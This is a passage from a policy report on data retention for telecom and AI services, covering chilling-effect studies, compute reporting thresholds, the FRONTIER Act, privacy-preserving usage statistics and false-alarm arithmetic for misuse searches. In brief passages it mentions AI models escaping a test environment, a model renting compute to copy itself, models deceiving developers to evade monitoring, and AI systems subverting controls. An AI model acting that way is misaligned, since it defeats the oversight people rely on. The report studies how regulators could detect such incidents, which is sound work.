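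Penalties are the weakest part of the Australian system. The law allows police to track a phone's future location only for offences that can carry at least three years in prison, or other serious offences. Anderson's inspectors found 24 cases in which New South Wales Police obtained future data to investigate public order offences punishable only by a fine. The police relied on the general offence of conspiracy to reach the threshold. The Ombudsman warned that a court might well find this unlawful. The police rejected his recommendations, and he could only promise to raise the matter again. He has made recommendations to Victoria Police for six years in a row, and has found Queensland's police non-compliant for seven.

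A law could give an overseer more leverage over the police without fines, which would come out of public money. An agency that failed two inspections in a row could lose the right to approve its own requests and have to send them to a judge until its files improved. The delay would give senior officers a strong reason to fix the problem.

Expiry dates force a parliament to reconsider a law, but they don't guarantee a narrower one. Britain's emergency retention law of 2014 expired at the end of 2016. After much more debate, Parliament replaced it with the Investigatory Powers Act, which gave the government wider powers, including over internet connection records. In the United States, by contrast, the authority for the NSA's phone records programme lapsed in 2020, after the agency had stopped using it.

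An expiry date is more useful if somebody has collected evidence by the time it arrives. In March 2008, ten weeks after German retention began, the Federal Constitutional Court let companies go on storing data but restricted its release to investigations of serious crimes (*Application for a temporary injunction in the matter of "data retention"*). It also gave the government until 1 September to report on the practical effects. A parliament could include the same reporting requirement in the law.

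### Whether people change their behaviour

None of these figures would reveal the harm to someone who doesn't call a drug counsellor because the phone company will keep a record of the call. Campaigners have long argued that retention deters such calls. The evidence comes from surveys, in which people report what they have done or would do, and from traffic data, which records what people actually did.

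The best-known survey is a 2008 poll of 1,000 Germans. Half said they would avoid contacting a marriage counsellor, psychotherapist or drug counsellor by phone or email because of retention. One in 13 said they had already avoided a call or email for that reason at least once, according to *Figures and statistics regarding data retention*. In another poll that year, one in 14 of 1,489 journalists said retention had harmed their contact with sources at least once.

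The gap between a half and a thirteenth is partly due to the questions, since most people didn't need a counsellor that year, but people also tend to overstate how they would react to something they dislike. Even the smaller figure depends on people's memory and their own understanding of their reasons, and it partly reflects a mistaken belief about the law. *Auswirkungen der Vorratsdatenspeicherung*, a question to the German government from Solms, Stinner and colleagues, points out that companies didn't have to collect internet data until January 2009, so anyone who avoided email in 2008 was avoiding a record that the law didn't yet require.

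A later survey suggests that public debate affects users more than the law in force. Patrick Breyer's *Survey* reports a 2022 YouGov poll in nine EU countries. Breyer, who opposed retention, commissioned the poll as a member of the European Parliament. In the poll, 34% said they would avoid contacting counsellors by phone or email if they knew the contact was being recorded. The share was 45% in Germany, where retention had been suspended for years, and 13% in Spain, where companies had been keeping everyone's metadata for more than a decade. Spaniards may have got used to retention or never noticed it.

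Traffic data avoids the problems of surveys. Researchers have used it to compare what people read and searched for before and after Edward Snowden's June 2013 disclosures.

*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined monthly visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. Visits had been rising before June 2013, but then dropped by roughly 20 to 30%, depending on the method of calculation, and the trend turned downwards. Penney didn't find a similar drop in visits to articles on less sensitive subjects.

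Part of this drop may be due to news events such as the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013. The bombing may have raised interest in terrorism just before the Snowden documents appeared, in which case some decline would have followed anyway. The visitor counts available at the time also left out people reading on phones, whose numbers were growing quickly. The comparison articles help correct for the missing phone readers but not much for the effect of news.

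In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, first released in 2014, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries. They had people rate how likely each term was to get them into trouble with the US government, and how embarrassing it would be if others knew about the search. In the United States, searches for the terms rated most likely to cause trouble fell by about two points on Google's 0-to-100 index. A later version covering 41 countries also found a fall in health searches, which is more troubling because people who don't look up a symptom may see a doctor later than they should.

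This study is less likely than Penney's to be distorted by outside events, because it compares many kinds of search term in many countries. But Google's index shows only how popular a term is relative to its own peak, so a change of two points can't be converted into a number of searches. Some people may also have run the same searches elsewhere. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, grew quickly after June 2013.

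Both studies measured the reaction to a sudden worldwide scandal about secret surveillance. A retention law that takes effect after a routine parliamentary debate would probably cause a smaller reaction, though the reaction might last longer if companies reminded users of the law. Penney's data ends 14 months after the first Snowden stories, and neither study shows whether people eventually returned to their old habits. Together, the studies make it likely that some people avoid sensitive subjects when they think someone is watching, and that far fewer do so than surveys suggest.

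### Withholding questions from AI services

Much less is known about AI services, and most of the research consists of interviews. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns Toward the Use of General-Purpose LLM Chatbots for Mental Health*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 Americans who had used general chatbots for their mental health. Some wrongly believed that the law protected these chats as it protects conversations with a therapist. Such users may be speaking freely because they don't know what the company keeps. If a logging law made them aware of it, some might become more guarded, and the law would appear to have caused a change that actually happened because they learned about existing practice.

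WildChat, a research project, provides some evidence of actual behaviour. It offered free access to OpenAI's models to people who agreed to let it collect their chats. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah et al., 2024) examined these chats and found that users had written about their sexual preferences and drug habits, among other things. So a notice about logging doesn't stop everyone from sharing sensitive information. But people who were bothered by the notice could stay away, and nobody counted the questions that the remaining users decided not to ask.

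OpenAI probably has the data for a better study. The 2025 court order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations covered consumer accounts but not most business ones. If the order made people more careful, the share of consumer chats about health, law and politics should have fallen once it became widely known, and recovered after it ended. The share of business chats on these topics should have changed less. People use work accounts for different things, so OpenAI would have to compare how much each share changed rather than the shares themselves.

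An experiment would be even more convincing. A company could show a random group of users a clear notice about how long it keeps their records, and show the others its usual settings page. If 5% of people normally ask a health question in a given week and the notice lowers this to 4.5%, the company would need about 28,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a small number for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The notice would have to be true, and an ethics board should be able to stop the experiment if it seemed to discourage people from asking for urgent help.

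### What an AI logging law should measure

Most telecom laws began without such measurements, and researchers had to reconstruct the effects years later. An AI law could require them from the start, and two should begin before companies have to keep any extra records.

| Measurement | What it would help to decide |
|---|---|
| Requests that fail because the company has deleted the data, by type and age of record, beginning a year before the mandate | Whether a mandate is needed, and for which records |
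| Share of chats about health, law and politics, beginning a year before the mandate | Whether users hold back |
| Accounts disclosed, divided into suspects, victims and others | How many people the requests reach |
| Requests refused, sent back or narrowed | Whether reviewers make a difference |
| Age of each record when police ask, with simple name lookups counted separately | Whether the retention period could be shorter |
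| What happened in a random sample of cases two years later | Whether the records helped |
| Errors, by who made them and how they came to light | Whether companies and police check their work |
| Notices to users sent, delayed and withheld | Whether people can challenge a request |

The sample of cases would take the most work, but it needn't be large. If an overseer followed 1,000 randomly chosen requests and found that the data had helped in 30% of them, the true share would probably lie between 27 and 33%. The overseer should read the case files instead of asking the investigators whether the data was useful, and should include requests that failed, as the Max Planck study did.

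To measure chats about sensitive subjects, the company has to sort chats by topic, which risks creating the records that users are worried about. It could reduce this risk by running a classifier on a random sample, publishing only the totals and deleting the labels immediately.

Companies and police should both report the number of requests, using the same definition of a request, so that the overseer can compare the two counts. Canada's government has just rejected a proposal for a yearly report on orders for subscriber information, which would have supplied some of these counts. The overseer's budget should also rise with the number of requests. IPCO's workload grew by 9% in 2024, but its budget for 2025–26 fell by about 4%, and it has warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections.

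The law should expire after about five years unless parliament renews it. That would leave time to follow cases from the first two years to their end. The overseer should publish the results at least six months before the renewal vote. If the government hasn't collected the figures by then, the retention duty should lapse, so that ministers who want retention to continue have a reason to measure what it achieves.

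## Reporting compute and overall AI use without naming users

A government doesn't need anyone's request times or IP addresses to learn who is training the most powerful models or how many people ask chatbots about their health. Only a few companies train such models, and chatbot companies can report the number of people asking about health as a total. Phone companies have long told regulators how many lines they run and how many minutes their customers talk, without handing over call records.

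A report on computing power describes a company or a training run, so it can't reveal a person's daily routine. It also usually goes to the government without a request, whereas a retained call record stays with the phone company until somebody asks for it. The main risk is to a company's commercial secrets. But a compute rule can still cover individuals if its threshold is low enough, as at least one American proposal would have done.

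### Checking who rents the chips

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that cloud companies, like banks, should have to identify their customers and report suspicious ones. Microsoft had also raised this idea. The proposal was partly a response to a gap in US export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but not from renting them. Egan and Heim preferred checks to a ban on renting because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip.

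Suppose a start-up wants to rent 30,000 chips for three months. Under this proposal, the cloud company would take these steps:

1. It collects the start-up's registration details and the names of its directors and owners, including anyone who holds at least a quarter of the company, and checks them against government registers.
2. It asks what the chips are for, in general terms, and whether the start-up will sublet any of them.
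3. It compares the start-up with the government's description of a high-risk customer, and reports a match.
4. It watches for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose, and keeps a record of its decision to supply or refuse the chips.

A customer might count as high-risk if it is on a US trade blacklist, has strong links to a country of concern, can't explain its funding, or wants far more computing power than the leading models need. The government would hear only about these customers. The checks would still collect personal data, including home addresses and dates of birth, but only on perhaps a dozen owners and key staff per customer.

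Egan and Heim also wanted cloud companies to confirm that each customer was a legal entity, in case an AI model tried to rent computing power to copy itself. That possibility has seemed less remote since OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment in 2026.

Banking also shows how such a scheme can fail. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston caused reports to rise sharply. Some customers then split their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. An AI developer could similarly split a project among several cloud companies. Egan and Heim suggest that the companies share information about their customers, but warn that US competition law may restrict this. Each company could instead report its largest customers to a government office, which would add up each customer's compute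 use across companies. But the government would then receive data on many customers who had done nothing unusual.

### Recognising a training run

Heim and colleagues developed the idea further in 2024, proposing that cloud companies keep records, help secure AI models against theft, verify some of what customers tell regulators, and cut off customers who break the rules. They argued that cloud companies can probably tell from billing and basic technical data how much computation a job used and whether it was training a model or running one for users.

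A service that answers users is typically busier by day than at night and constantly exchanges data with the internet, while a training run keeps its chips steadily busy with little outside traffic. Much of the information is in the customer's order, which has to specify how many chips the customer wants and how to connect them.

A cloud company that doesn't open its customers' files can't tell what data a model was trained on or whether the developer ran a promised safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", in which hardware shields a customer's data even from the cloud company, will eventually let customers prove these things without revealing anything else.

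Usage patterns have become harder to interpret since 2024 because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempted answers and learns from the successful ones. Writing those attempts uses chips in much the same way as serving customers, and the work can run on separate clusters. A lack of outside traffic is still a clue that a cluster is being used for training. But a rule that counted only computation that looks like a traditional training run would miss a good deal of training, and one that counted every chip-hour would include companies that only run popular services.

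Many leading developers own their data centres or work closely with the company that does. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to computing power a company supplies to itself. But a company has little reason to report itself, so its records would need an outside auditor. Customer checks are most useful for finding developers the government doesn't already know about.

### What became of the American rules

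President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to write rules for both cloud companies and AI developers.

The January 2024 proposal would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The identity check would have applied however little computing power a customer used, so a student in Lagos who rented one small server would have had to identify herself. This was much closer to keeping records on individuals than Egan and Heim's plan, which would have applied only to customers using enough computing power to train a frontier model.

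The proposal for developers followed in September 2024. Companies training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or planning to do so within six months, would have had to report to the department every quarter. The owners of very large clusters would have had to report too. The department would have asked about their plans, security and safety test results.

The department had finished neither rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the quarterly reports. The identity check also rested on an order that Trump had signed in January 2021, so that proposal was easier to revive. In May 2025 the department instead issued guidance that cloud companies may need an export licence if they know a customer will train a model for Chinese military intelligence or weapons programmes. The guidance lists warning signs to look for and keeps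 part of the idea of a high-risk customer, but it doesn't require companies to check every foreign customer. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to the remote use of chips.

### Who a threshold covers

The number of chips needed to reach a threshold is the total number of operations divided by what one chip can do in the time available. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in theory, but in training it may manage 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations needs

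10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 29,000 chips.

The run takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Lower thresholds cover very different customers.

| Threshold, in operations | Hardware needed | Rent at $2 per chip-hour | Who might reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 29,000 chips for 100 days | $139 million | The largest AI companies |
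| 10<sup>25</sup> | 2,900 chips for 100 days | $14 million | Well-funded AI companies |
| 10<sup>23</sup> | 29 chips for 100 days | $139,000 | Start-ups and university groups |
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 1 chip for 3 days | $139 | Hobbyists |

A threshold on everyday use would affect individuals even sooner. A model performs roughly two operations per token for each of its active parameters (the internal numbers it uses to process that token), so a model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per token. A programmer whose agents process ten million tokens a day would use about 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations a year, several times the lowest threshold in the table. It would take about 137,000 such programmers to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year. A rule on AI use could therefore use the training threshold and cover only very large business customers.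 A much lower threshold would need a clear reason for including ordinary people.

### Thresholds in Europe, California and Congress

The European Union and California already use compute thresholds, and a bill in Congress would create a federal one.

| Rule | Threshold for training | What developers report | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | The model, within two weeks; serious incidents; computing power used, on request | Duties began in August 2025 |
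| California's SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup>; extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Safety incidents, normally within 15 days; risks from internal use, normally every three months | In force since January 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10<sup>26</sup>; extra duties at two higher levels of revenue and spending | Safety incidents within 72 hours; ownership; risks from internal use, normally every three months | Bill in the House |

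The EU threshold is ten times lower, so it covers more developers. The EU is also the only one of the three to ask developers how much computing power they used. Crossing 10<sup>26</sup> makes a developer subject to California's law and the FRONTIER Act, but neither requires it to disclose the total. Neither requires cloud companies to report a developer that crosses the threshold without reporting it, although the companies' billing records would be a good way to catch one.

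Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a registry of "large frontier developers", meaning those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would file its names, addresses, contacts and main owners. A privately held company would have to list everyone who holds a stake of at least 5% or held one in the previous five years. A large developer that operated a frontier model without filing would face a penalty of $10,000 a day. The registry would contain nothing about users, models or chips.

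Every developer above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue, would have to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the loss of control of a model, certain catastrophic harms, and cases in which a model dangerously deceives its developer to get round monitoring. Each report would have to give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, and state whether it involved internal use.

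None of these fields identifies a user. But the Commerce Department could add more fields by regulation, much as Canada's cabinet could choose the metadata that companies keep under Bill C-22. The U.S. bill could easily rule out users' names and prompts unless they were necessary to explain the incident. A separate duty, to tell law enforcement within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, might well require a user's name.

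The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reporting, and names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. Incidents in California would then have to be reported to the federal government within a fifth of the time state law normally allows.

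LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The FRONTIER Act will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

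### How AI companies use their own models

Companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. A log of customers' requests would not include this use, and a cloud company might see only that its client's chips were in use.

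In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. ARI had set out a more detailed version that August in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). It would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These developers would file confidential quarterly reports, modelled on the accounts that listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and would report a major change within four business days.

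The most important figure would be the share of computing power that goes to autonomous AI research. Developers would also report how much of the AI's work people check. Suppose AI systems doing research at a company used 40% of its research computing power in spring and 60% in summer, while the share of their work that staff reviewed fell from 10% to 2%. The government could see from these figures that human oversight was weakening, without reading any employee's messages.

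ARI prefers these figures to developers' estimates of how many hours of human work the AI has replaced, because an inspector can check the figures. The figures can still mislead, since one large experiment may use more computing power than a thousand important decisions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a study published by the research organisation GovAI, suggests tracking several measures, including how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert controls.

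The ARI proposal also contains a retention mandate, which would penalize developers who don't keep the internal records behind their reports. Those records would probably show what individual researchers asked the models to do, so they need a deletion date and limits on access. ARI does not set either for the developers' own copies.

ARI would require public summaries only for information on safety, evaluation and oversight, which is less useful to competitors. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock and Mehta, 2026) also distinguishes public documents from private reports to regulators, and discusses how to reduce the risks of disclosing each kind of information.

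### Publishing totals about users

Statistics on what the public does with AI are harder to produce safely, because a person or a program has to read the chats first. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system for producing such statistics.

1. A model summarises each chat in a sample, under instructions to leave out names and other identifying details.
2. Software groups similar summaries.
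3. A model gives each group a title and a short description, such as "help with writing CVs".
4. The system discards any group that comes from too few accounts or chats.
5. A model checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that might identify someone.

Anthropic used Clio to group a million chats, and its analysts could study the groups without opening the conversations. In a test on about 20,000 artificial chats whose topics were already known, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

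The privacy of the results depends on models following their instructions at several stages, and Clio gives no mathematical guarantee of privacy. Anthropic's safety staff can also use a version that links groups to accounts, under stricter access controls. This helps them find networks of spammers, but the same software then also produces leads on individuals. A law requiring such statistics should make companies destroy the link between groups and accounts once they have calculated the totals.

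OpenAI took a similar approach in a 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT. Classifiers sorted the messages, so the researchers didn't read them. When the researchers matched users with data on their jobs, a secure system released results only for groups of at least 100 people.

A minimum group size doesn't stop people from learning about smaller groups by subtracting one total from another. Suppose a company publishes only counts of 25 or more accounts. One table shows that 60 accounts in a small town asked about bankruptcy, and another shows that 59 of them were on the free plan. Both counts are large enough to publish, but the difference reveals that one paying customer asked. Residents who know who pays for the service may be able to identify that customer.

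An attacker could also fill a group with fake accounts. With the same minimum of 25, he could open 24 and have them describe a rare illness he suspects his neighbour has. If the group then appears in the published results, someone else has probably asked about the illness too.

Adding random noise to each total makes both attacks much less reliable. *Differential privacy* is a precise rule for how much noise to add. Let *D* be a set of records that includes Ruth, the bookkeeper who looked up invoice fraud, and *D′* the same set without her. For any possible published result *t*, the rule requires

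Pr(*t* from *D*) ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × Pr(*t* from *D′*)

and the same with *D* and *D′* exchanged. The number ε sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε protects people better. With ε = 1, a published total can change the odds that Ruth's records are in the data by a factor of at most 2.7. Somebody who had thought it an even chance could become at most 73% sure.

If each person counts once in a total, the noise changes the total by about 1/ε on average, or about one person when ε = 1. Each new figure weakens the protection. To publish the total every week for a year with the same overall protection, a company would have to divide ε by 52, and each weekly figure would then be wrong by about 52 people on average. An error of that size would hardly matter in a national total of 200,000, but it would make the town's total of 60 almost useless. A regulator therefore has to choose between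 frequent figures and local ones.

A group's description can reveal a secret even when the totals are noisy. In 2025 Google researchers presented Urania, a system that applies differential privacy to the whole process. It adds noise when it groups the chats and again when it chooses keywords, then writes each description using only those keywords. The descriptions can be less specific as a result, which is usually acceptable for public statistics.

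### Small groups of companies and old thresholds

These methods work because millions of people use chatbots, but only a few companies train frontier models. If a state published the total computing power used by its two AI developers, each could subtract its own share and learn the other's. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to anonymise and aggregate any information about incidents that it publishes in its yearly report to Congress and the president. With so few developers, readers could still often guess which one had lost control of a model. A regulator could give broad ranges or delay the figures by a year, but some totals will have to stay confidential.

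A single large customer can cause the same problem in usage statistics. If one hospital accounts for most of the medical AI use in a region, the regional total mostly measures that hospital's use, even if hundreds of its staff have their own accounts. Statistical agencies often withhold a total when one firm contributes too much of it, and rules for AI statistics should require the same.

Confidential reports also put many trade secrets in one place. A series of quarterly filings could show when a developer will finish its next model and how far it has automated its research. The FRONTIER Act would limit access to officials who need to see the reports, and ARI would exempt trade secrets from freedom of information requests. Neither measure would stop hackers like those who broke into the American phone companies. Regulators could reduce the damage from a breach by collecting ranges where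 they don't need exact figures.

Choosing a threshold that will last is harder. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition burdens fairly harmless models. Any fixed number becomes outdated because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for five years, a model that now takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train would take about 5.5 × 10<sup>23</sup>. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost roughly $770,000, which some university groups could afford.

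If a government kept lowering its threshold, a rule meant for a few giant companies would gradually extend to hundreds of small developers. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by letting the Commerce Department raise the threshold but never lower it. However, the law could then fail to cover a small company with a dangerous model. Egan and Heim would allow both raising and lowering the threshold, as the EU does. ARI would adjust the threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a definition based on what models can do, but its $100 million spending test would keep most small developers out.

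A spending test is a sensible way to limit who must file routine quarterly reports, since small developers can least afford to write them. It works poorly for incident reports because the theft of a dangerous model matters just as much if the model was cheap to train. Before lowering a compute threshold, a regulator should publish an estimate of how many more companies, university groups and individuals would have to report.

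## Three record-keeping rules compared for one AI service

Police can't use totals and compute reports to find out who used an AI model to write a piece of malware. The company has to keep records of individual users for that, and lawmakers have to decide which users the records cover and how long the company keeps them.

Suppose an invented AI service has 100 million users, who each send 20 requests a day. A thousand of the users are malicious, meaning that they use the service to prepare serious crimes. The company keeps usage records for 30 days for its own reasons, though real companies' periods vary widely. Parliament is considering three rules:

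- Rule A would make the company keep everyone's records for a year.
- Rule B would make it keep a year of records only for 200,000 users whose identity it has verified because they want high-risk capabilities, such as help with breaking into computers. Of these, 500 are malicious.
- Rule C would let police order the company to preserve particular accounts' records from the 30 days it keeps anyway.

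All these numbers are assumptions, and the results depend on five more. An automatic search of the records flags 99% of malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones. Police requests arrive on average 60 days after the event, and half of them concern verified users. Under Rule C, police preserve 1,000 accounts a year.

| Result | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records kept because of the rule | 730 billion | 1.46 billion | At most 600,000 |
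| People exposed if thieves copy only those records | 100 million | 200,000 | 1,000 |
| Malicious users flagged by a search | 990 | 495 | No search |
| Innocent users flagged by a search | About 100,000 | About 200 | No search |
| Share of flagged users who are malicious | 1% | 71% | No search |
| Later police requests the company can answer | 99.8% | 70% | 39% |

### Records held and people exposed

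The total for Rule A is 100 million users × 20 requests × 365 days. Twenty requests a day is probably too many for a chatbot. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT counted about 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users, or fewer than four per user per day. That rate would reduce the total to about 135 billion. For AI agents, which can send hundreds of requests for one instruction, 20 may be far too few. The number of users is modest, since OpenAI had more than a billion by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

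Storage would cost too little to deter a parliament from choosing Rule A. If each record takes 500 bytes, 730 billion of them would fill 365 terabytes, which would cost about $7,300 a month at an assumed $20 per terabyte. Most of the expense is in securing the data and answering requests. Australian telecom companies spent about 37 million Australian dollars on their retention duties in 2024–25 and recovered about 19 million from the agencies that used the data, according to the Department of Home Affairs.

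The number of people exposed by a breach depends on which records the thieves copy. The company's ordinary 30-day logs cover every user under all three rules, so copying them would expose data on 100 million people even under Rule C. Rule A would mainly increase the number of records exposed per person, from 600 to 7,300. It would also expose former users. If 2% of users left each month and were replaced, a year of records would cover about 124 million people.

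Rule B would expose far fewer people, but their records could be unusually valuable to a thief. Some of these users would be testing the security of banks or power grids, and their logs could show which systems they had found to be weak. The group might also be much smaller than 200,000. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes thousands of users in about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces.

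### Searching for malicious users

Under Rule A, the search flags 990 of the 1,000 malicious users. It also flags 0.1% of the other 99,999,000 users, or about 100,000 people, so a flagged user is about 99% likely to be innocent.

The same search does much better under Rule B because malicious users are less rare there. The odds that a flagged user is malicious are

odds before the search × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate).

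The ratio in brackets is 99% ÷ 0.1%, or 990, under both rules. Under Rule A, the odds start at about 1 to 100,000 and rise to about 1 to 100. Under Rule B, they start at about 1 to 400 and rise to about 2.5 to 1, a probability of 71%. But the company keeps no long-term records of the other 500 malicious users, so a search under Rule B can't find them.

People have long made this argument about surveillance. Schneier's *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2006) publicised a similar calculation by Floyd Rudmin, a professor at a Norwegian university. Rudmin concluded that the NSA couldn't find terrorists by searching everybody's data unless terrorists were much more common and the search much more accurate. Facial recognition has the same problem. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* describes a system in Wales that flagged 2,470 people as potential criminals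 and was wrong about 2,297 of them, or 93%.

Supporters of such searches can fairly reply that investigators could apply a second test before arresting anyone. The search under Rule A reduces 100 million people to about 101,000. If the second test were just as accurate and made unrelated mistakes, about 91% of the people flagged by both would be malicious. But a second classifier reading the same log would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes. A useful second test needs new information, such as the chats themselves. Investigators would then have to read the conversations of about 100,000 innocent people, which would take more than 8,000 hours at five minutes per person.

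The results change a great deal with some assumptions and hardly at all with others.

| What changes | Malicious share of flagged users, Rule A | Malicious share of flagged users, Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 71% |
| Detection falls to 50% | 0.5% | 56% |
| False alarms rise to 1% | 0.1% | 20% |
| False alarms fall to 0.01% | 9% | 96% |
| Ten times as many malicious users | 9% | 96% |
| Only 50 malicious users get verified | 1% | 20% |
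| Only 2 malicious users get verified | 1% | 1% |

Better detection would barely improve Rule A's results. Even if the search found every malicious user, they would still make up only 1% of the users flagged, because nearly all the flags are false alarms.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is probably much too optimistic. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (Drew, Brautbar et al., 2026) describes how the security company CrowdStrike looks for customer accounts being used to attack or probe its products. The system relies largely on metadata, such as browser details, IP addresses and actions in the account. Its first filter had to flag up to 2.5% of events to catch 40% of the known abuse, and 20% of events to catch all of it. These rates are for events rather than users, and a second stage ranks the flagged events before investigators see them. But if the first filter's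 40% and 2.5% applied to users, Rule A would flag 2.5 million people, of whom 400 would be malicious. Rule B would flag 5,000, of whom 200 (4%) would be malicious.

Classifiers that read content can do better, but researchers often allow many false alarms when testing them. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 ways of spotting misuse in AI agents' conversations, measuring how much each caught while wrongly flagging fewer than 10% of harmless ones. At that limit, a search under Rule A could flag up to 10 million innocent people.

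It also matters whether the rate applies to users or to requests. An innocent user sends 7,300 requests a year, so a classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1% of requests at random would flag almost every innocent user at least once a year. To flag only 0.1% of innocent users in a year, it could wrongly flag no more than about one request in 7.3 million. Real mistakes tend to fall repeatedly on the same people, so the actual requirement is less strict. But a company could still quote a rate of 0.1% per request and wrongly flag a large share of its customers.

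Rule B's 71% depends mostly on the assumption that half of all malicious users would get verified, which no published figures support. Criminals have good reason to avoid verification. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires individuals to show a government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. It also requires data retention for everyone enrolled, except some organisations with an exemption. A criminal who knew this might use a stolen account or an ordinary model instead. If only two of the 200,000 verified users were malicious, they would be as rare as in the general population, and Rule B's search would be no more precise than Rule A's.

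Verified users would probably cause more false alarms too, because testing a system's defences looks much like attacking it. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that its safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate security work and temporarily limit access while the company reviews it. *ADR* (2026), a paper on a system that monitors AI agents inside companies, reports that in real use, 34% of the alerts that reached human reviewers were correct, 49% were false, and 17% correctly identified risky but non-malicious behaviour, mostly by the companies' own security testers. That result is respectable for a workplace tool, but well below 71%.

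The share also depends on who counts as malicious. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, for example, covered every kind of rule-breaking. Suppose a million users of the invented service broke its terms in some way, and the search was designed to find all of them. About 91% of its flags would be correct, but fewer than one in a thousand flagged users would be preparing a serious crime. A government could therefore make a search look accurate by defining misuse broadly.

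### Answering police requests after a crime

Police who already know which account they want don't need a search, so false alarms don't arise. They need the company still to have the records. The calculation assumes that delays follow an exponential distribution, in which short delays are the most common and longer ones become steadily rarer. With an average delay of 60 days, the share of requests that arrive within *T* days is

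1 − *e*<sup>−*T*/60</sup>.

The company could answer 39% of requests if it kept records for 30 days, 95% if it kept them for 180 days and 99.8% if it kept them for a year. Under Rule B, it could answer 99.8% of requests about verified users and 39% of the rest, or about 70% overall.

Delays in real requests appear to be longer. In the European Commission's 2011 figures, about 70% of requests were for data up to three months old and 90% for data up to six months old, which fits an exponential distribution with an average of about 77 days. The Australian Federal Police ask for much older data. Only 38% of the data they requested in 2024–25 was less than three months old, which fits an average of about 188 days.

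| Average delay | Answered with 30 days of records | With 180 days | With a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 63% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 60 days, as assumed | 39% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 77 days, fitted to the EU figures | 32% | 90% | 99% |
| 188 days, fitted to the Australian Federal Police | 15% | 62% | 86% |

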